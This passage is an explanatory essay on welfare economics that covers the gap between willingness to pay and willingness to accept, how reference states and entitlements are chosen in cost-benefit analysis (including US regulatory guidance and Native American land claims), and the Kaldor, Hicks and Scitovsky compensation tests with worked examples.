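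Under third-generation prospect theory, a person with a $\lambda$ of 2 would pay at most $6.67 for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning $20, and would sell it for no less than $13.33. In an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata that Knetsch and colleagues describe, people would pay $5.60 on average for such a ticket and would sell it for $10.87. The ratio of the selling price to the buying price was therefore 1.9, close to the theory's ratio of 2.

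The match disappears when we look at individuals. Chapman and colleagues measured WTA and WTP for two lottery tickets in four surveys totaling about 4,000 US adults, with real money at stake. The usual gap appeared in every survey, but people with larger gaps were no more loss averse. This held for all three measures of loss aversion and every correction for noisy answers. The amount a person would accept also barely predicted the amount they would pay.

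Other studies have found mixed results. Chapman and colleagues note that Dean and Ortoleva (2019) found a positive link among highly selected students, and that Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann (2022) found one for a physical object in a German sample of non-students. Fehr and Kübler (2022) found no link in a representative German sample. Chapman and colleagues suspect that their result differs from the student result because the participants were different, since their own data hint at a positive link among the 5–10% of people who scored highest on an intelligence test. That would not explain the positive result among German non-students.

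The representative samples are evidence against treating the gap as a direct measure of how much people dislike losses. The gap may instead reflect caution. Someone who is unsure whether a ticket is worth $5 or $10 to her may refuse to pay more than $5 and refuse to sell for less than $10. This would also fit the large gaps for unfamiliar goods such as wetlands, which people probably find hardest to price. Lunn and Lunn suggest instead that people try to profit from each deal, as traders do. They found that people who valued the good relatively little set a proportionally higher WTA, while people who valued it more set a proportionally lower WTP, a pattern that standard models of loss aversion do not predict.

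### Whether the experiments produce the gap

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that the gap may come from misunderstandings about the experiments. Someone used to bargaining might name a high price when selling and a low one when buying, even if the rules give her no reason to.

Economists try to prevent this with incentive-compatible procedures, which reward honest answers. For example, the researcher can draw a price at random and buy the mug at that price if it is at least the minimum the seller said she would accept. Exaggerating cannot raise the price she receives, but it can lose her a sale she would have wanted. Plott and Zeiler used such a procedure, trained people in it and let them practise. They found no statistically significant gap for mugs.

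Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated Plott and Zeiler's experiment in 2011. They too found no significant gap for mugs, but they found one for lottery tickets under the same procedures. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Public Goods* (Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues, 2020) cites this work and a 2015 study by Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler as evidence that Plott and Zeiler's result does not hold for other goods and other groups of people.

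Knetsch and colleagues instead think that Plott and Zeiler's design unintentionally shifted people's reference state, so that the sellers no longer saw the sale as a loss. They cite an experiment by Knetsch and Wong (2009) in support. They may be right, but their explanation makes loss aversion hard to refute unless researchers can establish the reference state independently. Otherwise, any failure to find a gap could be explained by saying that the reference state must have moved.

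The two large reviews also disagree about how experimental procedure affects the gap. Horowitz and McConnell found larger ratios in incentive-compatible experiments, whereas Tunçel and Hammitt found smaller ones. Both concluded that hypothetical questions could not explain the gap on their own. Horowitz and McConnell thought the evidence on practice was mixed. When Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran three practice rounds with pens before a round that counted, the ratio only fell from 6 to 5. Tunçel and Hammitt, who had more studies, found that experience narrows the gap. They also found smaller gaps in more recent studies, and changes in the studies' characteristics explained only part of this trend.

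Vossler and colleagues applied the procedural argument to a public good, the protection of wetlands in northern Quebec. They asked each person to vote yes or no on a single proposal, with a payment that everyone would have to make or receive if it went ahead. Among people who thought the survey had at least a moderate chance of influencing the government, WTA was only 1.0 to 1.2 times WTP. When the researchers did not account for these beliefs, their estimate of the ratio was implausibly large and imprecise.

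The study reviewed 45 earlier surveys, and none met all of its design standards. Part of the tenfold ratio for public goods may therefore come from people who did not take the question seriously. Still, this is one survey about one region, and people who expect a government to listen to them may differ from others in ways that also affect their answers.

### Where the choice of measure matters most

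The choice between WTP and WTA seems to matter least where people regularly trade the good for money. Workers trade safety for money when they choose between jobs. If each worker accepts £500 a year for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, then 10,000 such workers receive £5 million for one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, and governments use it to decide how much to spend on safety.

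Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2014) compared workers who moved to riskier jobs for more pay with workers who gave up pay for safer ones. The first group's choices reveal WTA and the second group's reveal WTP, and the two values did not differ significantly. Viscusi (2015), in *Reference-Dependence Effects in Benefit Assessment*, also reports no evidence of significant reference effects in labour-market estimates. Knetsch and colleagues argue that WTA is the right measure for the risk of early death, but if the labour-market finding is correct, using WTA instead of WTP would change the value placed on that risk very little.

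Surveys about health risks that people do not normally trade give very different results. Knetsch and colleagues describe a study of pesticides in which shoppers wanted nearly nine times as much to accept a small increase in the risk of injury as they would pay for an equal decrease. Only a quarter of the participants would accept more risk for a lower price, and the ratio comes from them alone.

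The gap between the two measures affects a decision only when the project's cost falls between them. Suppose the people affected by a project would pay £1 million for it in total. If their WTA is 1.2 times as high, as in the Quebec survey, the choice of measure matters only if the project costs between £1 million and £1.2 million. With Tunçel and Hammitt's average ratio for environmental goods, it matters if the project costs between £1 million and £6.2 million. Analysts therefore most need to justify the reference point for public goods and health risks with no market, where the size of the gap is also most uncertain.

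Horowitz and McConnell use undeveloped land to give a rough idea of the stakes. If the public held the development rights, builders would have to pay people to give up the land, but if the landowners held them, the public would have to pay to preserve it. With a ratio of seven, they estimate that about seven times as much land would be preserved in the first case as in the second. With their median ratio, the same reasoning gives less than three times as much, which is still a large difference.

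## Choosing between the status quo and an entitlement as the baseline

Horowitz and McConnell's estimate for undeveloped land depends on who initially holds the right to build on it. An analyst can usually find that in a land registry for a particular field, but there is often no register of rights to clean air, quiet or safety, so the reference state has to come from elsewhere. Even where the law is clear, the people affected may not accept it.

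### Where a reference state comes from

Suppose a factory has discharged waste into a river for twenty years, and the council is deciding whether to pay for a clean-up. The clean-up is a gain compared with last year, when the river was dirty, but compared with the year before the factory opened, it only gives back what the villagers lost. So anyone who uses "what held before" as the baseline still has to pick a date. If the factory is going to close in three years and the river will then recover by itself, the clean-up may be worth little compared with what would happen anyway, because it adds only three years of clean water.

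Legal rights give another possible baseline. If the factory discharges more waste than its permit allows, the villagers are entitled to a cleaner river than they have, though not to a clean one. They may also believe they have a moral claim to the whole river, because their families fished there long before anyone issued permits.

The remaining candidate for the baseline is expectation. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people judge an outcome against what they recently expected. If a minister promised villagers in spring that their river would be clean by autumn, and they believed her, a river that is still dirty is a loss to them, even though it has not changed.

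Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith (2016), in *Asking Willingness-to-Accept Questions in Stated Preference Surveys*, distinguish a person's status quo, which is her actual situation, from her reference condition, which is the situation she measures gains and losses against. Someone who has lost her job but usually works may use having a job as her reference. A man with a passing illness probably uses good health, but a man who has been ill for years may have come to see illness as normal. An observer who knows only their circumstances cannot tell which reference each of them uses, and Whittington and colleagues found that survey researchers had not systematically tested which one respondents use.

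Laws can create a reference state as well as reflect an existing one. Knetsch (1994), in *Environmental Valuation*, describes how drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania could choose between a cheap car insurance policy that limited their right to recover damages and a more expensive one without the limit. The cheap policy was the default in New Jersey, and the expensive one was the default in Pennsylvania. Overwhelming majorities in both states kept the default, although the prices differed substantially and switching took little effort. Some drivers may have taken the default as advice, but many probably came to regard the policy they had as theirs.

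### Restoring what people had

If people judge changes from a reference state, an improvement is not always a gain. Knetsch and colleagues therefore choose between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) based on the state people regard as normal, not the direction of the change.

The clearest case Knetsch and colleagues give is a physical assault. Stopping the assault is an improvement, and analysts usually value improvements by willingness to pay (WTP), so they would ask what the victim would pay to make it stop. But if she paid the most she was willing to, she would by definition be no better off than if the assault had continued. The measure makes sense only if being beaten is her normal condition. Knetsch and colleagues would instead ask for the least she would accept to let the assault continue, which treats not being beaten as normal.

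They treat an oil spill in the same way. Nadia again has wealth of 100, and a spill lowers the quality of her surroundings from 2 to 1, which cuts her utility from 200 to 100. If a court awards her the 50 she would have paid to prevent the spill, she has wealth of 150 at quality 1, so her utility is only 150. To make her whole, as lawyers call returning her to 200, the court must award her WTA of 100.

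Knetsch and colleagues would still use WTA for a partial repair, such as a crew removing only half the oil, because the residents remain below their reference state throughout. They also think it doesn't matter whether people could foresee the harm. Drivers know that accidents happen, but a driver who has one still suffers a loss relative to not having one. Their view conflicts with an expectations account, in which the reference point already includes any risk that people fully expect.

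The choice of baseline could change policy decisions. Knetsch and colleagues point to a 1991 study by Alan Krupnick and Paul Portney of air pollution controls in the Los Angeles basin, which suggested that the costs might exceed the benefits. Krupnick and Portney measured the benefits by what people would pay for fewer illnesses. If residents regard healthy air as normal, the benefits should instead be measured by the payment they would accept to go without it (WTA). That might change the conclusion, but there is no way to know without an estimate of WTA.

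In 1993 a panel advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended using WTP for environmental damage because it was the conservative choice. Knetsch replied that it is conservative only in the sense of being too low, and that damages set too low neither deter polluters nor compensate their victims. He allowed one exception, for cases where WTP already exceeds what a project would bring in. If a project would bring in $5 million and people would pay $6 million to prevent its damage, WTP is enough to reject the project, since WTA would normally be even higher. If they would pay only $4 million, WTP doesn't settle the question, because WTA could still exceed $5 million.

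The assault example is persuasive partly because the normal state is also the rightful one, but the two can differ. Suppose a gangster has collected protection money from a shop every week for ten years, until the police stop him. He regards the payments as normal and would demand a large sum to give them up, but hardly anyone thinks a planner should count his loss at that price, or perhaps at all. So knowing which state people are used to is not enough to choose the baseline. The assault example also relies on a judgement that nobody should have to endure being beaten. Knetsch and colleagues treat the reference state as largely an empirical matter and do not supply such a judgement.

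### Psychological entitlement

C. Leigh Anderson and Richard Zerbe make the moral judgement part of the reference state. In a chapter of Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012), they argue that people measure gains and losses from what they believe is rightfully theirs, which may differ from what they legally own. They call this belief psychological entitlement.

Feeling entitled to something differs from being sentimentally attached to it. A woman who learns that her ring belonged to her grandmother may want more money to sell it, because it now means more to her. Her reference state has not changed, since she owned the ring all along. If she instead believes that a ring in a museum was stolen from her grandmother, her reference state is one in which she has the ring, so she sees its absence as a loss. She may even refuse to pay anything to get it back, out of indignation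 at having to buy what she considers hers. Her willingness to pay would then be a very poor guide to what the ring means to her.

When ownership is in doubt, Anderson and Zerbe propose giving the property to whoever values it most, with each party's value calculated as

$$V = (1 - P) \times WTP + P \times WTA$$

where $P$ runs from 0 to 1 and represents how strongly the party feels that the property is theirs. Suppose a tribe could pay $2 million for a forest but would not part with it for less than $20 million, while a timber company values it at $8 million whether buying or selling. The tribe's value is $2 + 18P$ million dollars, so the tribe should get the forest if $P$ is above one third. In an ordinary auction the company would win every time.

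The formula has two weaknesses. If no sum would persuade the tribe to give up the forest, its WTA is infinite, so even the faintest sense of ownership outweighs any finite bid. The formula also measures how strongly people feel a claim, not whether the claim is justified, so it would give weight to the claim of the slave owner in Nozick's example, who presumably felt very sure that he owned his slaves.

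Anderson and Zerbe apply the idea to Native American land. Many tribes recognised rights to use land, to manage it and to keep others out, but no right to sell it. The US government then changed those rights. It made at least 322 recorded treaties with tribes between 1778 and 1886, and the tribes had very limited choices when they agreed to some of them. In 1887 Congress began to divide reservations that tribes had held in common into private plots, allotting 160 acres to the head of a family. Anderson and Zerbe suggest that common land carries an especially strong sense of entitlement, because the customs and religious traditions that made sharing work also led people to see the land as belonging to all of them.

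In the 1863 Treaty of Ruby Valley, the Western Shoshone let settlers use their land but did not cede it. The United States now claims most of it as public land and has set up a trust fund as payment, worth $26 million when Anderson and Zerbe wrote. The Shoshone have repeatedly refused the money. Carrie Dann, a Shoshone elder, explained that "there is no price for it".

### The Black Hills

An even larger sum remains unclaimed for the Black Hills of South Dakota. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States set the hills aside for the Sioux and agreed that any later sale would need the signatures of three quarters of the adult men. After prospectors found gold there, Congress took the land in 1877 under an agreement that only about a tenth of the men had signed.

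In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation for this taking. The award was $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus 5% annual interest since then. Simple interest over 103 years added about $88 million, for a total of roughly $105 million. Compound interest would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion, so the sum depended heavily on how the courts assumed the money would have grown if the government had paid on time.

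The fund had passed $900 million by 2012, according to Anderson and Zerbe, and the eight Sioux tribes were still refusing to take it.

The two sides agreed that the Sioux had been entitled to the land in 1877, but the Court treated the taking as complete and based the payment on the land's market value at the time. The tribes continued to use their ownership of the hills as the baseline. From that baseline, the award looks like the price in a sale they never agreed to, and accepting it would mean giving up their claim. The Muckleshoot, a tribe in Washington State, had to take money for lost fisheries, but kept their claim alive by regarding the money as payment for a temporary intrusion.

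Such refusals show that recognising an entitlement and paying the market price for it need not bring people back to their reference state. They do not show exactly what the land is worth to those who refuse, because a refusal could reflect sentiment, a moral claim, or a judgement that holding out will bring the land back. Anderson and Zerbe concede that it is hard to say how much of such claims is expediency, and they leave proper tests of their theory to later work. One test would be to tell some people in a mug experiment that they may decide who uses the mug, tell others that they may only drink from it for a while, and see whether the first group asks for more.

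### The baseline in US regulation

In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the review of major regulations, issued Circular A-4, which tells US regulators how to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. The fullest account of the baseline is in OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), a revision that OMB has since withdrawn.

OMB told agencies to forecast what would happen without each regulation and to measure the regulation's effects against that no-action baseline. If a harm is getting worse, it gets worse in the baseline too. Because the forecast includes laws and rules already in force, the legal status quo becomes the reference point. An agency that reverses a recent rule has to measure the effects against a world in which that rule applies as first issued.

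There were exceptions. When an agency first carried out a new law, OMB generally wanted it to leave the law out of the baseline, since otherwise the analysis could miss much of the effect. Agencies also sometimes issue an interim rule, which takes effect before the final version is settled. The main baseline excluded the interim rule if the agency was making it permanent and included it if the agency was withdrawing it. OMB allowed several baselines in one analysis, as long as the agency only compared costs and benefits measured from the same one.

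Viscusi (2025), one of OMB's peer reviewers, wanted firmer rules. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, he argued for using the status quo as the baseline unless an agency has credible evidence that conditions will change. He and James Hamilton had found that the EPA often assumed hypothetical changes in land use when it analyzed polluted sites. These assumptions had no sound empirical basis but affected the estimated benefits.

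The choice between WTP and WTA is a separate matter. The 2003 Circular describes WTP as the measure economists tend to think most appropriate, but accepts that WTA can be valid. Knetsch and colleagues quote EPA guidance from 2000 which explains that WTP is generally used because it is often easier to estimate. In 2023 OMB gave the two measures equal standing and explained that they "differ in who starts with the good or service". An agency that lacked data for one measure could still use the other, but had to consider which way this might bias the result. Viscusi objected to the equal treatment and wanted OMB to insist on WTP unless an agency could show that its WTA figures were valid.

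OMB rescinded the revised Circular A-4 early in 2025 and brought back the 2003 text. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, record that the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. The dispute was mostly about provisions other than the baseline. *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) lists a lower discount rate, more attention to who gains and loses, and the counting of climate effects worldwide, all of which generally made regulations look better. The baseline hardly changed, since the 2003 text also starts from the world without the proposed action. Robinson (2025) notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that, oddly, OMB had not withdrawn a similar revision to its guidance on federal spending when she wrote.

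Nothing appears to have replaced the 2003 Circular by late 2026. Cordes (2026) describes Circular A-4 as a durable framework that has served six presidential administrations. Speck (2026) reported in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* that two researchers at the Tax Law Center were arguing in November that tax rules should be exempt from the requirement to weigh costs and benefits, so the requirement was evidently still in force then.

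It is less clear how much the guidance now affects decisions. In its *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), the White House tells agencies to assess the costs and benefits of both regulating and not regulating. But according to *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026), the administration has also directed agencies to repeal or cut back rules based on whether a statute requires them, regardless of the costs and benefits.

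### Repealing a safety rule

Suppose a rule requiring automatic shut-off valves on gas heaters costs $40 million and prevents 200 serious burns a year. The people at risk would pay $30 million a year to get this protection if they didn't have it, but would want $60 million a year to give it up if they did. This gap is smaller than in the typical experiment.

Repealing the rule causes 200 burns a year, which count as losses if the baseline is a world with the rule in force and as forgone gains if the baseline is a world without it. The choice of baseline does not change the number of burns, but it may change the price an analyst puts on them.

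| How the analyst values the protection | Adopt the rule, at a cost of $40m? | Repeal the rule, to save $40m? |
|---|---|---|
| From whatever is now in force | No (worth $30m) | No (worth $60m) |
| From a world without the rule (WTP) | No (worth $30m) | Yes (worth $30m) |
| From a right to safe heaters (WTA) | Yes (worth $60m) | No (worth $60m) |

In the first row, whether a country should have the rule depends on whether it already does. A government without the rule should not adopt it, and a government with the rule should not repeal it, even if the two countries are otherwise identical. In the other rows, the answer is the same wherever the country starts. The baseline matters here only because the $40 million cost lies between the WTP and the WTA.

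An agency that follows Circular A-4 and uses WTP falls in the second row when it repeals a rule. Its baseline is the rule in force, so it reports the burns as losses, but it values them as if the world without the rule were normal. The agency could use WTA instead under the 2003 text. WTA fits better under the test OMB gave in 2023, because the public starts with the protection.

Unrecoverable costs are a less controversial reason to treat adoption and repeal differently. If $15 million of the annual cost pays for valves that are already in people's heaters, repeal saves only $25 million a year until those valves wear out. Keeping the rule for now is then worthwhile even at the WTP figure of $30 million. In 2023, OMB asked agencies to separate costs that nobody can recover from those that repeal would save. The savings claimed for a repeal are often contested. In *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*,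 Farber (2026) calls the EPA's claims of huge savings from ending key environmental rules a house of cards.

The baselines can also differ because of timing. Suppose one administration issues the rule in March, effective the following January, and the next one cancels it before then. Nobody has a valve yet, so nobody loses anything relative to the status quo, but relative to the no-action baseline, people lose protection they were about to get. Under OMB's 2023 guidance, analysts would count that protection in full. But if most people never heard of the rule, they won't feel they are losing anything, and WTP may describe how they value the protection better than WTA does.

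### Does the status quo deserve protection?

When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. This made sense if the baseline was the legal status quo, since the owners were losing property and the enslaved people were gaining freedom. But if the baseline is any decent account of what people are entitled to, the enslaved people had suffered the losses and the owners owed them compensation.

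In *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), Cass Sunstein made the general case against treating the status quo as a neutral baseline. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court had struck down a law that limited bakers' working hours. Sunstein argued that the Court treated the existing distribution of wealth and rights as natural, so a law that changed it counted as interference and needed a justification, while leaving it alone counted as neutral. But the existing distribution was a product of law, including the rules of property and contract, so keeping it was also a choice.

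Using the status quo as the baseline favors people who already hold something if the planner values what people have at WTA and what they lack at WTP, as in the first row of the table, or gives losses extra weight. They get this advantage whether or not they came by their holdings fairly. A defender of the status quo can reply that measuring from a state does not mean approving of it. That reply is correct for a plain sum of utilities, where the baseline cancels out, but it fails in these cases.

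Another defence of the status quo is that people build their lives around what they have. Someone who took out a mortgage based on her salary suffers from a pay cut in a way she would not from missing a rise. The public seems to agree that this matters. Knetsch describes surveys in which most people thought it unfair to cut wages because unemployment had gone up, but found it much more acceptable to reduce a customary bonus. People's reliance on what they have is a good reason to count the harm from disruption, which a planner can include in the utilities or reduce by phasing changes in slowly, but it is a weaker reason to protect all of an unfair advantage, including the part nobody relies on.

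### Does an entitlement beg the question?

The opposite complaint applies to entitlement baselines, since using one assumes an answer to the question being asked. If the council wants to know whether the villagers should have a clean river, it cannot start by assuming that they have a right to one. That assumption makes the clean-up count as repairing a loss, which raises its measured value and may be enough to justify the project. The factory could just as easily assume a right to discharge waste.

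The objection is strong when the only ground for the entitlement is that the analyst favours it, but much weaker when the entitlement has another source. The law against assault does not depend on a cost-benefit study, and neither did the treaty of 1868. A planner can take rights like these as given and ask how best to respect them. Where the right itself is in dispute, as with the river, the analyst should calculate the result from both starting points. If the clean-up passes from both, nobody has to settle who owns the river. If it passes from only one, the dispute is about rights, and more precise valuation will not resolve it.

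People may also disagree about what they are entitled to, which complicates adding up their valuations. Whittington and colleagues imagine a government that promised free piped water years ago and never delivered. Three quarters of the population have given up hope and see their poor supply as normal, while the rest still regard piped water as their right. If there are 100 households, each would pay $10 a month for piped water or accept $30 a month to go without it. When the analyst uses the measure that fits each household's reference state, the 75 resigned households contribute $750 at $10 each, and the other 25 contribute $750 at $30 each. A quarter of the households therefore account for half the measured benefit because they use a different reference point.

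At a cost of $1,200 a month, the project passes because its total benefit is $1,500, but it would fail if the benefit were measured by everyone's willingness to pay, which totals only $1,000. The project might also be impossible to fund, because the households that regard water as a right may refuse to pay the fees that the others pay.

Whittington and colleagues draw on a textbook by Robert Sugden and Alan Williams to distinguish two kinds of analyst. One accepts each person's reference state as it is. The other works from assumptions that the government chooses, and the government may judge some people's reference states unfair or illegitimate. The second approach lets the planner treat all 100 households alike by using either WTP or WTA for everyone. Someone still has to choose between the two measures, though, and choosing WTP because most people have lost hope would reward the government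 for breaking its promise.

### When people adapt

One objection to any fixed baseline is that people get used to their circumstances, as the resigned households did. If residents have lived with a polluted river for thirty years, it may seem artificial to value a clean-up as though they had just lost the river.

Knetsch and colleagues accept that people adapt, and think that adaptation usually affects the size of the harm but not the reference state. A man who loses a leg and learns to walk with an artificial one is better off than he was just after the accident, so he would ask for less money to forgo a treatment that fully restored him. But he may still regard having two legs as normal, in which case WTA remains the right measure and is smaller. This seems plausible for sudden injuries, but less so for slow changes or for conditions people have had for most of their lives, such as a long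 illness that a patient has come to see as normal.

If reference states do shift, it is not obvious that a planner should follow them. A polluter could make the damage count for less by delaying the clean-up long enough. But a baseline that never moves has problems too. Jeremy Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that an old claim to land can weaken as circumstances change, partly because other people have come to depend on the land. The tribes that refuse payment can partly answer this argument, because they have kept pressing their claims and the other side should not benefit from having ignored them.

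### When people move the baseline

When compensation depends on a reference point, people have a reason to change it. Whittington and colleagues report that in South Asia people often move to places where a government has announced a dam, so that they can claim compensation when the reservoir floods their homes. If losses are measured from the day before the flood, these newcomers lose a home like everyone else. A government can deal with this by counting only people who lived there before the announcement, which means using an earlier status quo as the baseline.

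People can use the same tactic when they claim an entitlement. If a person will receive WTA by saying the water was always rightfully hers, and only WTP otherwise, she has an obvious reason to say so. Whittington and colleagues warn researchers to allow for such answers when asking people about their reference states. A treaty or a written promise is harder to invent, which is one advantage of using entitlements that can be checked rather than ones people only feel they have.

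The no-action baseline is a forecast, so whoever makes the forecast can influence it, as the EPA's assumptions about land use show. Companies can also change it without meaning to deceive anyone. If heater makers start fitting valves a year early because they expect a rule, heaters will already be safer when the agency does its analysis, and the rule will seem to achieve little. Robinson therefore recommends reporting the effects of early compliance separately from the effects of the agency's own decision. Otherwise, an official who looked only at the remaining effect might drop the rule as unnecessary, and the makers could then stop fitting the valves.

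## Adding gains and losses across people

All 100 households in the piped-water example wanted the project, so the analyst only had to decide how much each household's gain was worth. But most projects make somebody worse off, so the planner has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and the choice of reference point can determine which outweighs the other.

### The two compensation tests

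In the 1930s many economists wanted to avoid weighing one person's welfare against another's. Lionel Robbins argued that nobody can verify a comparison between two people's utilities, either by watching what they do or by examining their own mind. *Distribution and Disputation* (Banzhaf, 2023) describes how this undercut the standard case for redistribution, which was that an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. It also left economists with little basis for judging any policy that made someone worse off.

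Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a test to get around this problem. A move passes the Kaldor test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. It passes the Hicks test if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to forgo it. Neither test requires anyone to pay, as Glick and Lozada (2021) stress in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*. They suggest that American legal scholars adopted such tests because every lawsuit has a loser, so courts cannot decide one using a principle that forbids losses.

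Economists usually apply the tests by adding up money, using compensating variations (CVs) for the Kaldor test and equivalent variations (EVs) for the Hicks test. If losses count as negative, the tests become

$$\text{Kaldor: } \sum_i CV_i > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{Hicks: } \sum_i EV_i > 0$$

These sums are stand-ins for the tests, and the Kaldor sum in particular can be positive when no adequate compensation is possible.

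### Ann and Bob

Suppose an airport can send its planes over Ann's house (state A) or over Bob's (state B). Ann prefers B, and would pay 60 to get it or demand 120 to forgo it. Bob prefers A, and would pay 50 to keep it or demand 100 to give it up.

| Reference state | Ann's value for B | Bob's value for A | Score of B relative to A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 (WTP) | 100 (WTA) | −40 | A |
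| B | 120 (WTA) | 50 (WTP) | +70 | B |

Each state ranks higher when it is the reference. The first row is the sum of CVs for a move from A to B, and the second is the sum of EVs for the same move, so the move fails the Kaldor test and passes the Hicks test.

An airport that followed the Kaldor test would never change the route, while one that followed the Hicks test could keep changing it indefinitely. If the planes fly over Ann today, the Kaldor test rules out a change because Ann would pay only 60 and Bob wants 100. If they fly over Bob, it rules out a change because Bob would pay only 50 and Ann wants 120. The Hicks test allows both changes because Bob cannot afford to stop the planes from being moved over him, and Ann cannot afford to stop them from being moved back.

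*A Neoclassical Theory of Use Value and its application to Social Decision-Making* (Lozada, 2024) gives a more extreme example, valuing goods in terms of other goods instead of money. In its two-person economy, applying the Kaldor test twice justifies taking everything from one person, while applying the Hicks test twice justifies taking almost everything from the other.

We can work out when the two sums will disagree. Suppose everyone's WTA is $k$ times their WTP, the winners would pay $G$ in total to get the change, and the losers would pay $L$ in total to prevent it. The change passes the Kaldor test if $G > kL$ and the Hicks test if $kG > L$, so the tests disagree when

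$$\frac{1}{k} < \frac{G}{L} < k$$

For Ann and Bob, $k$ is 2 and $G/L$ is 1.2. With the median experimental ratio of 2.60, the tests disagree unless one side would pay at least 2.6 times as much as the other. Disagreement is therefore most likely for projects that mainly shift a benefit from one group to another, such as a new flight path.

### When a move and its reverse both pass

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found that the Kaldor test can also fail in the opposite way: a move and its reversal can both pass. This cannot happen with Ann and Bob, because each would demand more to give up a state than they would pay to get it, which favours whichever state is the reference. A Scitovsky reversal can arise when the goods available for compensation differ between the two states.

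Suppose Clara and Dan live on bread and wine. Clara gets 2 units of utility from a loaf and 1 from a bottle, while Dan gets 1 from a loaf and 2 from a bottle. Their village can plant its land with wheat or vines.

| Crop | Clara has | Dan has | Clara's utility | Dan's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 2 loaves | 6 loaves, 4 bottles | 4 | 14 |
| Vines | 4 loaves, 6 bottles | 2 bottles | 14 | 4 |

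A switch from wheat to vines passes the Kaldor test. Clara could keep 3 loaves and give Dan everything else, which would leave her with 6 and him with 17, so both would be better off than under wheat. But the switch back also passes. Dan could keep 3 bottles and give Clara everything else, leaving him with 6 and her with 17, and both would be better off than under vines.

The cause is a mismatch between what the land produces and who owns it. Dan is rich when the land grows wheat, which suits Clara's tastes, and Clara is rich when it grows vines, which suit Dan's. Hypothetical compensation lets the analyst combine the goods of one state with roughly the distribution of the other, and this combination is better than either state as it stands.

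Scitovsky proposed accepting a move only if it passes the Kaldor test and the reverse move fails it. A move must therefore pass both the Kaldor and Hicks tests, since it passes the Hicks test exactly when the losers could not compensate the gainers for reversing it. The rule prevents contradictory recommendations, but it doesn't settle the wheat and vines case or the Ann and Bob case. W. M. Gorman showed in 1955 that when there are more than two states, a planner following the rule can still accept a series of moves that ends where it began.

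Some lawyers and philosophers have used the reversal to question benefit-cost analysis as a whole, according to *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*. That criticism seems too sweeping, because the village's choice changes both the mix of goods and who is rich, whereas a new bus shelter hardly changes either.

### A positive sum without possible compensation

A further fault, specific to the sum of CVs, is that it can be positive even when the winners could not compensate the losers (Boadway 1974, *The Welfare Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis*).

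Suppose the village always has 8 loaves and 8 bottles, and a policy changes only who owns them. At first Clara has 2 loaves and Dan has everything else, so Clara's utility is 4 and Dan's is 22. Afterwards Dan has 2 bottles and Clara has everything else, so Clara's utility is 22 and Dan's is 4. No division of the goods could make both of them better off than they were at first, because Clara got her utility of 4 from the goods that Dan would miss least.

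The CVs depend on the new prices. Clara now owns some of both goods, so in equilibrium the prices match her tastes, at 2 for a loaf and 1 for a bottle. Her goods are worth 22, and she could get back to her old utility by spending 4, so her CV is 18. Dan's goods are worth 2. He would need 11 bottles, costing 11, to get back to his old utility of 22, so his CV is −9.

The sum is +9, so the policy appears to pass the Kaldor test. But if Clara gave Dan 9, he would try to buy 11 bottles in a village that has only 8. The price of wine would rise, and the 9 would no longer compensate him. The reverse policy also scores +9, by the same calculation with the names and goods swapped.

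The sum goes wrong because it takes the new prices as fixed, although paying the compensation would change them. When a policy only redistributes a fixed stock of goods, the error always runs in the same direction, because the sum of CVs cannot be negative. At the new prices, the villagers' old shares would together cost the same as their new ones, since the total stock is unchanged. To be as well off as before, each villager needs at most the cost of their old share, and less if they can switch to goods that have become cheaper. Lozada notes that the sum is strictly positive for a move between two efficient allocations if relative prices change and people can substitute one good for another.

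Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, conclude that if the government can transfer money freely, a positive sum is necessary but not sufficient for compensation to be possible. A negative sum therefore means that Ann could not compensate Bob, while a positive sum does not settle whether she could. In their analysis, the contradictions disappear entirely only if all households have almost identical preferences of a special kind, in which rich and poor would spend an extra pound in the same way. Compensation would then change neither the pattern of demand nor prices. Real households do not have such preferences, though for a small project the change in prices may be too slight to matter.

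For larger changes, the effect on prices can determine which outcome is judged better. *Agglomeration and welfare of the Krugman model in a continuous space* (2022) compares an economy whose industry is concentrated in one city with an economy whose industry is spread out. Farm workers far from the city lose from the concentration and would pay to prevent it, but their payments would disturb the prices on which the calculation depends. The paper therefore treats the payments as infeasible and concludes that concentration is better by the Hicks test at any positive transport cost. Because this result depends on ruling out the payments, it is little guide to how much the farm workers lose.

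### Whether the choice of measure hides the real question

Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP-WTA Disparity for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, thinks the argument over WTP and WTA is partly a distraction. He argues that the gap between WTP and WTA makes the two tests more likely to conflict, but that they could conflict without it.

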